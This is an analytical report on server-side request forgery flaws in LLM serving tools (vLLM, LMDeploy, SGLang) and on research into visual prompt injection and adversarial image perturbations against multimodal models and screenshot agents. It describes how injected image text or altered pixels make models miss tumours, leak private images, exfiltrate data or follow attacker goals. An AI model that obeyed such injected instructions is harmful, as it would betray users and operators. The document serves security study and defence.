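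CVE-2026-73560 arose in vLLM's preparation code for a single model, MiMo-V2-Omni, so only servers running that model were exposed. The code fetched image and audio links from the client directly, bypassing both the protected loader and the rule on local files. A client could therefore name a file on the server's own disk, and vLLM would open it if its process had permission. OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) gives 0.26.0 as the fixed release and lists affected versions back to 0.1.0. Version 0.1.0 came out years before MiMo-V2-Omni existed, so the list greatly overstates how long servers were at risk.

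The Nemotron-VL flaw, in which one model's code changed the pixel limit for the whole program, had a similar origin. Code added for a new model can skip a protection that the rest of the program relies on. A check must therefore cover every code path that can fetch a link. Developers can test the paths they know about, but they also need a way to stop new code from opening its own connections.

CISA recorded that a demonstration of the attack was public for CVE-2026-24779 and CVE-2026-73560 within a day of their publication. It recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-6242 or CVE-2026-25960 at the same early stage. None of these entries reports an attack on a real vLLM server. The evidence of attempts at this kind of attack comes from a less widely used program.

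### The attack on LMDeploy

LMDeploy is a serving toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Until release 0.12.3, its image loader fetched any link without checking whether it led to an internal address, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). vLLM's developers had disclosed nearly the same flaw in their own loader six months earlier. The LMDeploy flaw has a severity score of 7.5, one point higher than vLLM's CVE-2026-73560, although the vLLM flaw also exposes local files. The scores differ only because the vLLM score is based on the assumption that an attacker needs an account.

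The security company Sysdig runs honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract and record attacks. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that GitHub listed the flaw in its main advisory database at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026. Someone attacked a honeypot running LMDeploy at 03:35 the next day, 12 hours and 31 minutes later.

That interval depends on the starting point. A notice had been on LMDeploy's GitHub page since 18 April, three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig excludes that period because such notices are hard to find unless one is watching the project. It also set up the vulnerable decoy only after the main listing appeared, so the decoy could not have recorded an earlier attack. The interval runs to the first attempt Sysdig saw, and others may have come sooner.

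The attacker sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes, all from one internet address. Six contained a media link. The attacker used the first to try to obtain credentials from the cloud metadata service and the next to test for a database on the same machine. Another link pointed to an outside service that records incoming connections, where a connection would have confirmed that the server could reach the wider internet. The attacker then looked up which functions the server offered and tried an administrative command that can disconnect machines in an LMDeploy cluster. That command required no authentication by default. The attacker finished with three more links to services on the local machine.

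The attacker switched between two models, and Sysdig infers that they expected some models to refuse suspicious requests. The switch is weak evidence of this because the server fetches a linked image before the model receives it, so a refusal would have come too late to prevent the connection. Also, the one request that Sysdig shows going to the second model contained no link.

No public exploit code existed at the time. Sysdig argues that attackers now build exploits straight from advisories, and that language models make this faster. The advisory did name the affected file and the missing check. But this flaw takes little work to exploit, because the attack is a normal image request with a link to an address the server should not contact. Sysdig reports no evidence from the session that the attacker used a model.

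The session shows that someone tried the flaw within a day, even though the software has only about 7,800 GitHub stars, roughly a tenth as many as vLLM. One visitor to one decoy is not enough to show how common such attacks are, and Sysdig names no real operator who lost anything. The damage to a real operator would have depended heavily on the cloud settings. Sysdig says that GPU machines often have broad permissions over stored models and training data, so stolen credentials could be valuable. However, Amazon's newer metadata service requires a token that a simple download request cannot obtain. An operator who enforced that version would have kept the credentials safe from this flaw, though the attacker could still have probed the internal network.

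### What the LMDeploy fix left open

LMDeploy began checking for internal addresses in release 0.12.3, and Sysdig confirms that the check blocks requests to the local services probed at the end of the attack. But it examined only the link the client sent. A website can answer a request with a redirect, an instruction to fetch the content from another address, and LMDeploy followed redirects without checking where they led. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* describes how an attacker could submit a link to a harmless-looking public site they controlled and have it redirect the server to an internal address. Content from the internal service could then reach the attacker through the model's answer.

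This second flaw, CVE-2026-63764, became public on 21 July 2026, three months after the first, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026). It affects releases up to 0.14.0. VulnCheck identifies the code change that fixes it but does not name a release that includes the fix. The flaw scores 7.7 under version 4.0 of the scoring system, which rates harm to the faulty program separately from harm to other systems. All the harm recorded for this flaw is to other systems.

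SGLang had a comparable flaw, CVE-2026-15974, in which an unchecked image link gave access to internal services and local files. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published it on 30 July 2026 along with five other SGLang vulnerabilities. CERT/CC had tried to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers without success, and no patch was available when it published.

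| Software and record | Made public | What went wrong | First fixed release | What the fix left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-6242 | October 2025 | No adequate limit on hosts | 0.11.0 | Servers with no allowlist set |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-24779 | January 2026 | Check and request read the link differently | 0.14.1 or 0.15.1 | The asynchronous method |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-25960 | March 2026 | The same mismatch in the asynchronous method | 0.17.0 | The batch runner |
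| vLLM, CVE-2026-34753 | April 2026 | Batch runner had no check | 0.19.0 | Code for MiMo-V2-Omni |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | April 2026 | No check for internal addresses | 0.12.3 | Redirects |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-63764 | July 2026 | Redirects not checked | After 0.14.0 | No further gap recorded |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-15974 | July 2026 | Links and file paths not checked | None at publication | The flaw itself |
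| vLLM, CVE-2026-73560 | August 2026 | One model's code skipped the loader | 0.26.0 | Redirects, unless the operator disables them |

vLLM and LMDeploy chose different kinds of protection. LMDeploy blocks internal addresses for everyone who installs the update, but still lets a client send the server to any public site. vLLM's allowlist is stricter, since it can exclude public sites as well, but it protects only operators who know their users' image sources in advance and take the trouble to list them. A service that accepts pictures from anywhere on the web can't use it. For such a service, limits on which machines the server can contact are more dependable, because they apply however a program reads the link and whichever part of the program sends the request.

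## Experiments with readable instructions placed in images

Words in an image can redirect the model that reads it, even if the image comes from a permitted address and decodes without error. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers have tested this with cancer scans, everyday photographs, private image collections and agents that operate a computer from screenshots. They report success rates from 0% to 100%, partly because the models and defences differ and partly because the studies define success differently.

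### Why a model obeys text in a picture

Developers train multimodal models to read text in images, and the template that labels the developer's and the user's turns does little to stop the models from obeying instructions in that text. An uploaded image is part of the user's turn, so text in it has the same label as the user's typed question, even if a stranger wrote the text. An agent's screenshot may have a separate label, but that label covers the whole screen, including the parts the agent needs for its task.

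Training a model to ignore every instruction in an image would make it less useful. A student who photographs a worksheet and types "help me with this" wants the model to follow the worksheet's instructions. The model has to judge from context whether the user would want it to follow an instruction, and an attacker can write one that seems to fit the context.

Written words can also outweigh the rest of the picture. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* that current models learn correlations between text and images but have no principled way to choose between them when they conflict. They write that, in practice, models often follow the text.

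### Misleading labels

This weakness is older than chatbots that accept pictures. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work that Gabriel Goh and colleagues published in 2021 on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. When Goh's team stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. CLIP had learned from captioned pictures on the web, where the words on a package or a shop sign are usually a good clue to what the picture shows. Because CLIP only scored captions, a label could make it misclassify a picture but could not make it follow instructions.

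Chat models are still vulnerable to misleading text placed in images. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues added captions to 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. The captions imitated the readout of a monitoring system and gave a false finding, such as "no bleeding" in a clip that showed bleeding. In February 2026 the researchers tested four models on eight tasks, such as spotting a polyp or a needle inside the patient. A caption that stayed on screen throughout cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL had the largest drop, from 70% to 16%. Even a caption in the first frame alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by nine percentage points.

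The study calls these prompt injections, but the captions on the clips contained no instruction. A model that relies on a monitor's readout makes a mistake that a person might also make.

For bleeding, the researchers also asked the models to assess colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The false caption caused errors in many of these intermediate answers, and o4-mini-high's accuracy on flow fell from 73% to 37%. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues infer that the caption disrupts perception and does not merely override the final answer. However, a model that had already accepted the caption could also produce the same intermediate answers by writing them to match it.

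### Instructions in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested actual instructions. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three of each type: liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, melanoma photographs, endoscopy images and stained tissue. The user asked for a description of the image, and the injected instruction was to report that the organ looked healthy. In mid-2024 they tested two Anthropic models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Reka Core, from the start-up Reka. They dropped Google's Gemini 1.5 because it would not process radiology images.

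A physician marked whether each answer missed the lesion. An answer did not count as a miss if it said it was leaving out a lesion as instructed, which is sensible because that statement would alert the doctor reading it.

| Model | Lesions missed, no injection | Lesions missed, with injection | Attack success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40 |
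| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51 |

The study defines the attack success rate as the miss rate with injection minus the miss rate without it. (By that definition, Claude 3 Opus should have 35 points, but the paper gives 33.) The subtraction matters because these models were already poor at the task. Reka Core missed 41% of the lesions without injection and 92% with it, so the raw miss rate would make the attack look almost twice as effective as it was.

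However, the figures combine injections through images and typed text. By design, a third of the injected runs had the instruction in the typed request, and another third had it in an earlier image in the same conversation. The earlier-image injections did less harm overall.

Writing the instruction in faint or tiny text made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked less well against the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions when the text was faint and 69% when it was clearly visible, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% and 58%. The Claude models probably could not read the faint text. If so, models that are better at reading faint text may be easier to attack with text that people overlook.

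Eighteen patients are too few to show which kinds of image are most at risk. Average success rates ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for stained tissue, but only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant.

In this scenario, the attacker has to alter the image before the model receives it, for instance at an outside imaging centre or through a malicious browser extension. Someone with that access could also swap the scan for another patient's, but adding a sentence to the image is easier and takes no skill in forging medical images.

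### Faint text in photographs

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well an instruction works when people are unlikely to notice it. They used photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and tried to make OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo output a fixed phrase instead of describing the picture. When the paper came out in March 2026, GPT-4-turbo was about two years old and OpenAI had released GPT-4o and GPT-5.

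When the text was plainly visible, the 12 phrasings of the instruction succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts. The success rate fell as the text became harder to see. Of three ways of blending the text into the background, one never exceeded 10% and another peaked at 25%. The third reached 41%, and when the researchers also changed the wording, the best of many combinations reached 64%.

A separate test varied the size of brightly coloured text. None of 800 attempts worked at the smallest size, and 303 of 800 (38%) worked at the largest. Each set of 800 covered eight phrasings with five tries per photograph, which implies only about 20 photographs per phrasing.

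The set-up favoured the attacker. Each request contained only a photograph, so the model had no user question to answer instead of following the injected instruction. Outputting a fixed phrase is also harmless, whereas a model might resist an instruction to leak data or spend money. Nagaraja and colleagues expect the attack to work on other models that can read text in images, but they tested only this one.

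### Copying a private image collection

Many assistants look up relevant material before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The October 2026 study by Jica and colleagues examines a system that does this with pictures. The system takes a picture and a short request, finds the most similar picture in a private collection, and passes all three to an image generator, which returns a picture as the answer. A hospital might use such a system to show a doctor a comparable scan.

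In the experiments, the attacker's picture contained a faint instruction to reproduce the retrieved picture, while the typed request was harmless. The attacker used each reply to choose later queries. The researchers built their own target systems from three public collections and tested two generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and the open model Lumina.

| Collection | Images | Share reached in 2,500 queries | Images copied, looser measure | Images copied, stricter measure |
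|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 79,793 | 1.1–1.3% | 593–611 | 103–264 |
| Scanned documents | 10,537 | 8.8–9.9% | 208–566 | 141–318 |
| General web images | 14,154 | 4.5–5.3% | 257–416 | 23–98 |

The ranges cover the two generators. The looser measure compares local features, such as corners and edges, and wrongly matched 5% to 13% of unrelated pairs. The stricter one compares pixels. Gemini also often copied the picture the attacker had sent rather than a retrieved one. On the radiology collection, 593 distinct images passed the looser test as copies of a retrieved picture, and 546 passed it as copies of the attacker's picture. Some images may have passed as copies of both, since the two pictures could be very similar.

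The attack copied almost as many images when the instruction was in the picture as when it was in the typed request. Over 500 queries per collection, it copied 585 images with the instruction in the picture and 607 with it in the text, counting any image that passed at least one measure. This is the most important result for an operator who checks only typed text. The researchers ran no detector on either version, so the result does not show that the picture would get past a check on images. They also ran each configuration only once, on systems without the safeguards of a commercial product.

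This kind of system is designed to show people pictures based on its collection, so ordinary questions would also expose some of the collection. With the attack, the system also makes faithful copies on a large scale.

### Agents that work from screenshots

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases for agents on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. In each case, the user gives the agent a harmless task, and a pop-up, message or email contains an instruction to do something else, such as upload a file of bank details.

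The study covers agents that control the whole computer from screenshots and agents that can only use a browser. It reports how often each agent attempted the attacker's task and how often it completed it. Three language models labeled each run by majority vote, and their labels matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions. The table gives completion rates for four of the eight agents.

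| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed nearly every attack on the shopping, travel and news pages as a browser agent, but at most 37% when it controlled the whole computer. Browser agents could also read the injected text as ordinary text in the page's code. The two groups of agents faced different test cases, and Anthropic's computer-use software had defences that the browser software lacked, so the results don't show that working from screenshots is safer.

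How often an agent attempted the attacker's task depended heavily on what the user had asked it to do. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues explain that a request to send something seems plausible when the agent is already writing emails.

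In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made the injected text visible only in the screenshot, so the agent could not have read it from the page code. Their pop-ups resembled routine website notices and did not show where the buttons led. Without defences, Qwen3-VL-8B completed the attacker's goal in 89.3% of runs as a browser agent and 92.0% as a computer-use agent. It is a small open model, and larger ones may resist the attacks better. The pop-ups are also closer to phishing than to the undisguised commands in *VPI-Bench*, and some people would click on them too.

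### What counts as a success

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues divide an attack into three stages. In diversion the agent reaches the attacker's page, in engagement it clicks or types there, and in compromise it completes the attacker's goal, such as signing in or downloading a file. In attacks that used such a page, their undefended browser agent reached it in every run but interacted with it in only 84.7%, so measuring diversion alone would have given a success rate of 100%. The compromise rate of 89.3% is higher than the engagement rate because it includes downloads that need no page. The criterion for compromise can also be lenient, since typing any text into the fake sign-in form counts.

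Attack success rates also depend on how a study counts partial successes. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of phone agents in Android apps, counts them as full successes. It reports a rate of 44.3% for GUI-Owl-1.5, a model specialised in operating screens, based on 39 complete and 8 partial executions in 106 cases. Counting only the complete executions would give 36.8%.

*MIRAGE* (2026), another test of phone agents, found all five agents it tested vulnerable. But it judged one action on one screenshot, so it cannot show whether an agent would have completed the attack. It also has no figures for the same agents on clean screens, so some of the apparent successes could be ordinary misreadings. The subtraction that Clusmann and colleagues used deals with this problem.

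| Study | What counts as success | Could a person see the text? | Result without added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues | More missed lesions than without the attack | Plain, faint or tiny | 33 to 67 percentage points |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | The model outputs the attacker's phrase | Plain, or blended into the background | 73–100% if plain, up to 64% if blended |
| Jica and colleagues | The output closely matches a private image | Faint | Up to 611 images in 2,500 queries |
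| Cao and colleagues | The agent completes the attacker's task | Plain | 0–100% |
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | The agent completes the attacker's goal | Plain, with a hidden destination | 89–92% |

The three studies that used faint text report no test of whether people notice it, so their claims about stealth rest on the researchers' judgement. Stealth matters if a doctor will look at the scan, but much less if an agent works unattended, and Cao and colleagues accept that a person would easily spot their injections. The user of such an agent sees only the final reply, which may not mention the extra action. *MIRAGE* found that the realism of the injected content did not predict whether an attack succeeded.

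These rates don't give the probability that an attack on a particular product will work. A product may shrink the image until faint text disappears, add its developer's rules to every request, or ask the user to confirm a purchase, all of which favour the defender. But most of these rates are for single attempts, and an attacker who can post images on many pages can try many times.

### Newer models

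Anthropic's tests are closer to real use because they include safeguards and repeated attempts. However, the published figures do not separate instructions in images from those in ordinary text. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

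These numbers also reveal something about the attacks. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten attempts would be enough to succeed 86% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ = 0.86

The rate after 200 attempts was still below that, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. An operator whose use resembles the easy scenarios therefore faces a higher risk than the average.

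Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 in its *System Card* (2026) of 24 July. According to The Decoder, no attack on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The rates for two other recent Anthropic models were 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5.

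Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it does not rule out a small risk. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The Decoder describes the near-immunity as applying to Anthropic's own software. A company that builds its own agent on the same model through an endpoint may lack some of that software's protections and would need to test its agent separately.

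## Experiments with pixel changes that people do not notice

A close look can reveal an instruction written in faint text, but it may not reveal an adversarial perturbation, which works through the image encoder and need not contain any words. Since 2023, researchers have reliably used perturbed images to control models whose internals they could inspect. Their results against commercial models vary widely, and ordinary compression often destroys the effect.

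### How researchers define a small change

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, define the altered image as

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original image, written as a list of colour values, and δ (delta) is a list of the same length that gives the amount added to each value. Each entry in δ is written δᵢ. The limit ε (epsilon) is the most that any single value may rise or fall. Papers usually write this limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest entry in δ, ignoring plus and minus signs.

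The attacker chooses δ so that the model's output moves towards a target. For prompt injection, the target is a command c*, and the definition adds a second condition:

f(x′, p) ⊨ c* for every p in P

Here f is the model, p is the user's typed request, and P is the set of requests a user might make. The symbol ⊨ means that the output contains, implies or carries out what the command calls for. Experiments can only approximate this condition, by measuring how often it holds for a sample of requests.

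A common limit on the change is ε = 8/255. Computers usually store a pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so each number can move by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. A pixel with the values 200, 120 and 40 could change to anything from 192 to 208 in red, 112 to 128 in green and 32 to 48 in blue. That allows 17 values for each colour and 17³ = 4,913 combinations for the pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them.

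The limit is only a rough guide to what people notice, because the same change is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel. Most of the studies below still use it, or automatic comparisons of the two images, to support their claims that the changes are hard to see.

### The 2023 experiments

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, July 2023) showed that pictures and sound recordings could carry instructions to two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Writing the instruction as plain text in the picture did not work on these early models. The researchers also failed to give a picture the same embedding as a written instruction, because the models represent pictures and text too differently. They succeeded by computing the change to the input from its effect on the model's output.

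In proofs of concept by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an altered recording made PandaGPT reply with a phishing message, and an altered picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate. An attack like the one on LLaVA first makes the model state the attacker's instruction in a reply. Chat software includes earlier replies in the model's input, so the model then follows the instruction for the rest of the conversation. The user can see the instruction in that first reply, which makes the attack easy to spot. The researchers set no limit on the size of the change and did not measure how often the attacks worked.

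Two months later, in *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) reported those measurements for a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. They tried to make the model output an exact sentence, send the user's text to an attacker in an email command, comply with harmful requests, or answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

| Largest change to a colour value | Exact sentence | Leaked text | Harmful request | False belief |
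|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |

When the target was an exact sentence, the attack never worked at a limit of 2/255 but nearly always worked at 4/255. The test used 1,000 requests that were not used to make the image, so the attacker did not need to know what the user would ask. The method failed to produce the chosen sentence only at the two tightest limits, although Ding and colleagues later wrote that it could not do so under such limits.

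The false-belief attack was much harder than the other three. The model had to apply the belief consistently, for instance by naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower. Bailey and colleagues report success rates of at least 80% for all four attacks, but the false-belief attack reached 85% only when they put no limit on the pixel changes. With a limit of 8/255, it worked on one of 20 questions.

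They also confined the change to a visible square, as an attacker might do if they controlled one advertisement on a page that an agent views by screenshot. A square in a fixed position covering 7% of the picture produced the exact sentence 95% of the time. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture to work as well.

### Answers that still fit the picture

If an attacker forces a model to reply with a fixed sentence, the reply ignores the user's question and looks broken. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, instead altered pictures so that the model answered the question properly but with a slant. In one example, a user asks how a sharp fall on a share-price chart might affect investors. LLaVA describes a loss of confidence when given the original chart, but presents the fall as a chance to buy when the chart has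 been altered to encourage a positive tone.

The researchers tested twelve attack goals on three open models, using 15 pictures with 60 test questions each. The goals covered tone, formality, language, political bias, promotion of a cryptocurrency and insertion of a link. On MiniGPT-4, the altered pictures raised the share of answers in Spanish from 0% to 80%, the share with a Republican slant from 0% to 45%, and the share that promoted the cryptocurrency from 0% to 51%. The attacker's link appeared in 22% of answers. A separate language model judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the original picture.

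For several goals, the altered picture worked better than a typed instruction to do the same thing. When the user's text asked MiniGPT-4 to promote the cryptocurrency, only 36% of its answers did. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on image descriptions had suppressed some of the underlying language model's abilities and that the altered pictures restored them.

The claim that images for all twelve goals worked about as well as typed instructions is overstated. The models already answered formally and in English almost every time, so success on those two goals means little. The image meant to produce a negative tone raised LLaVA's rate of negative answers only from 3% to 5%, and it lowered InstructBLIP's from 26% to 18%. Most of the tests also allowed pixel changes of up to 32/255, four times the common limit. When the limit was 16/255, MiniGPT-4's rate of positive answers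 fell from 44% to 26%, while the rate for unaltered images ranged from 8% to 18% in different tests.

### Whether an altered image works on another model

The experiments described so far depended on white-box access, meaning the researchers could see the model's internal numbers and calculate how each colour value affected the output. Anyone can do this with an openly released model. Outsiders normally have only black-box access to a commercial model, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs. The usual workaround is to compute the change on open models and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also affects the commercial one.

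Early attempts to transfer instructions between models failed. Bailey and colleagues tested images made for LLaVA on another open model, BLIP-2, and images made for BLIP-2 on LLaVA, and none worked. An image made for both LLaVA and InstructBLIP succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, repeated the test on more than 40 open models, with images meant to make a model help with harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was made for, but hardly any worked on other models, even when the researchers made one image for eight models at once. The exceptions were closely related models. If a second model had started out identical to the first and differed only in some training data, an image made for the first raised the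 second's score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Images made for eight close relatives of a target model worked on it almost fully, unless the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), typed attacks transfer between models of the same family. The images' failure to transfer therefore seems to be due at least partly to the kind of attack, and not only to the models.

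Pixel changes can also make a model misidentify what a picture shows. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, point out that many multimodal models rely on pretrained image encoders such as CLIP and may inherit their weaknesses. If one encoder mistakes an image for a dog, others may therefore do the same. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which the browser versions of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's assistants all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These examples were selected, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

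Published success rates for this kind of attack depend heavily on how closely the model's description must match the attacker's target. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a much stricter count, which requires a similarity score of at least 0.9. By that count, its own attack succeeded between 3.3% and 15.0% of the time on recent OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. The two papers used different attacks, so the stricter count may not explain the whole gap. Both papers measure whether the model's description matches the attacker's target, so their results do not show whether the model would follow an attacker's instructions.

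### Hidden sentences and commercial models

Ding and colleagues tried to get a chosen sentence, not just a chosen subject, out of four commercial models. They combined a very faint overlay of the sentence with a perturbation computed on open image encoders, and kept the total change within 16/255. The perturbation made the encoders' output for the image resemble their output for a picture of the written sentence. This partly replaces the problem of transferring an instruction to another model with the easier one of transferring a picture's content. Success against GPT-4o fell from 74% to 22% when the researchers left out this resemblance, and to 54% when they left out the overlay.

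In one test, the models had to describe 100 pictures, and the attacker tried to make them recommend looking up a conference instead. In the other, the models had to answer 100 multiple-choice science questions about pictures, and the attacker tried to make them reply that none of the options was right.

| Model | Success when describing pictures | Average similarity to the target sentence | Success on science questions |
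|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.34 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.25 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.35 | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.03 | 2% |

A language model scored how similar each reply was to the target sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. For the descriptions, this is far looser than the exact match that the paper says it requires. Even if every failed attempt had scored zero, the successful replies to GPT-4o's pictures could have averaged no more than

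0.339 ÷ 0.74 = 0.46

Many of those replies must therefore have only partly matched the target. Some may have mentioned the hidden words without acting on them. The science questions give firmer evidence because the average similarity was almost the same as the success rate (0.820 and 82% for GPT-4o), as expected if nearly every success was a close match. A larger test of 1,000 pictures gave success rates of 65% for GPT-4o, 54% for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini 2.5, so the results do not depend on a lucky sample.

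The hidden-sentence attack almost always failed on Claude 4.5, but the study does not establish why. Although nobody in these studies tried it on Claude 4.6 or 4.7, the success rates of dog-for-panda attacks on those models are a reason not to assume that they share Claude 4.5's resistance. Both of the attacker's goals were mild, and a model that will recommend a website might still refuse to forward private email.

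### Changing how the model reads the question

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an altered picture that changes how the model interprets both the picture and the user's request. The user's words stay the same, but the model treats them as a different question. For example, a user might ask about the setting of a photograph and receive an answer to "What is the animal in the picture?" that names a sheep, even though the photograph contains no sheep.

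Earlier attacks mostly targeted the embeddings that leave the image encoder. This attack targets the middle layers of the language model, where the model combines information from the picture and the request. The choice of layer made little difference, however. On MiniGPT-4 with the Vicuna language model, the attack succeeded 90% of the time when it targeted the middle layers, 89% for the early layers and 87% for the final layers.

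The researchers tested six open models with 500 pictures from each of three public collections. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on the model each image was made for and 66% of the time on average on other models, with a range from 13% to 96%. Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six, was the hardest target at 13% to 29%, even for images made on its predecessor. On one collection, images made on less similar models succeeded against it only 9% to 11% of the time. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on close similarity between models.

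Three features of the design make 66% an optimistic figure for a real attacker. First, the figure uses whichever source model gave the best result for each target, which an attacker might not know in advance. Second, the attacker must know the user's exact request, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so the method does not suit a picture posted for strangers to find. Third, the measure of success may not distinguish a misread question from a misread picture. An older attack that only makes the picture resemble the target scored 41% on the same measure, and 95% against BLIP-2 on one collection. The study did not test any commercial model.

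### Photographs that models decline to analyse

Shao and colleagues altered personal photographs so that models would refuse to analyse them. They found that the protection depends on how well a photograph's owner can guess what a stranger will ask. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, the refusal rate across six models and four collections of pictures averaged 95% when the owner had guessed the exact question, 91% when the owner had prepared for similar questions, and 86% when the owner had prepared only for general ones. In the comparison test, LLaVA-1.5 never refused the unaltered pictures.

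Protection took 10 to 46 minutes of GPU time per picture on LLaVA-1.5, depending on how many questions the owner prepared for. It also weakened over repeated questions in a conversation, with refusals falling from 88% to about 70% when the owner used general preparation.

A snoop can easily remove the protection by adding slight random noise to the picture. This brought refusals on LLaVA-1.5 close to zero, while the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92% to about 80%. Someone searching thousands of photographs for addresses may accept that loss, although Shao and colleagues consider noise an insufficient countermeasure because of it. The picture's owner also needs white-box access to the models that the snoop might use. The researchers could protect one picture against several open models at once, with refusal rates of 80% to 90% for three of them, but they did not test closed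 models.

### What compression and resizing do to the effect

Images usually change before they reach a model. JPEG compression discards fine variation that people hardly see, and a perturbation consists largely of such variation. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so if an attacker has raised one value by 8 and lowered the next by 8, averaging them cancels the changes.

| Study | Access to the target | Effect on other models | After JPEG compression | After resizing |
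|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | White-box | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bailey and colleagues | White-box | None on an unseen model | Large movable patches survived best | Not tested |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | White-box | Some on open models, little on GPT-4o | About the same as unaltered pictures | Not tested |
| Ding and colleagues | Black-box | 2–82% on four commercial models | Not tested | Not tested separately |
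| Yang and colleagues | Both | 66% on average, open models only | 6–25% success | 5–39% success, with padding |
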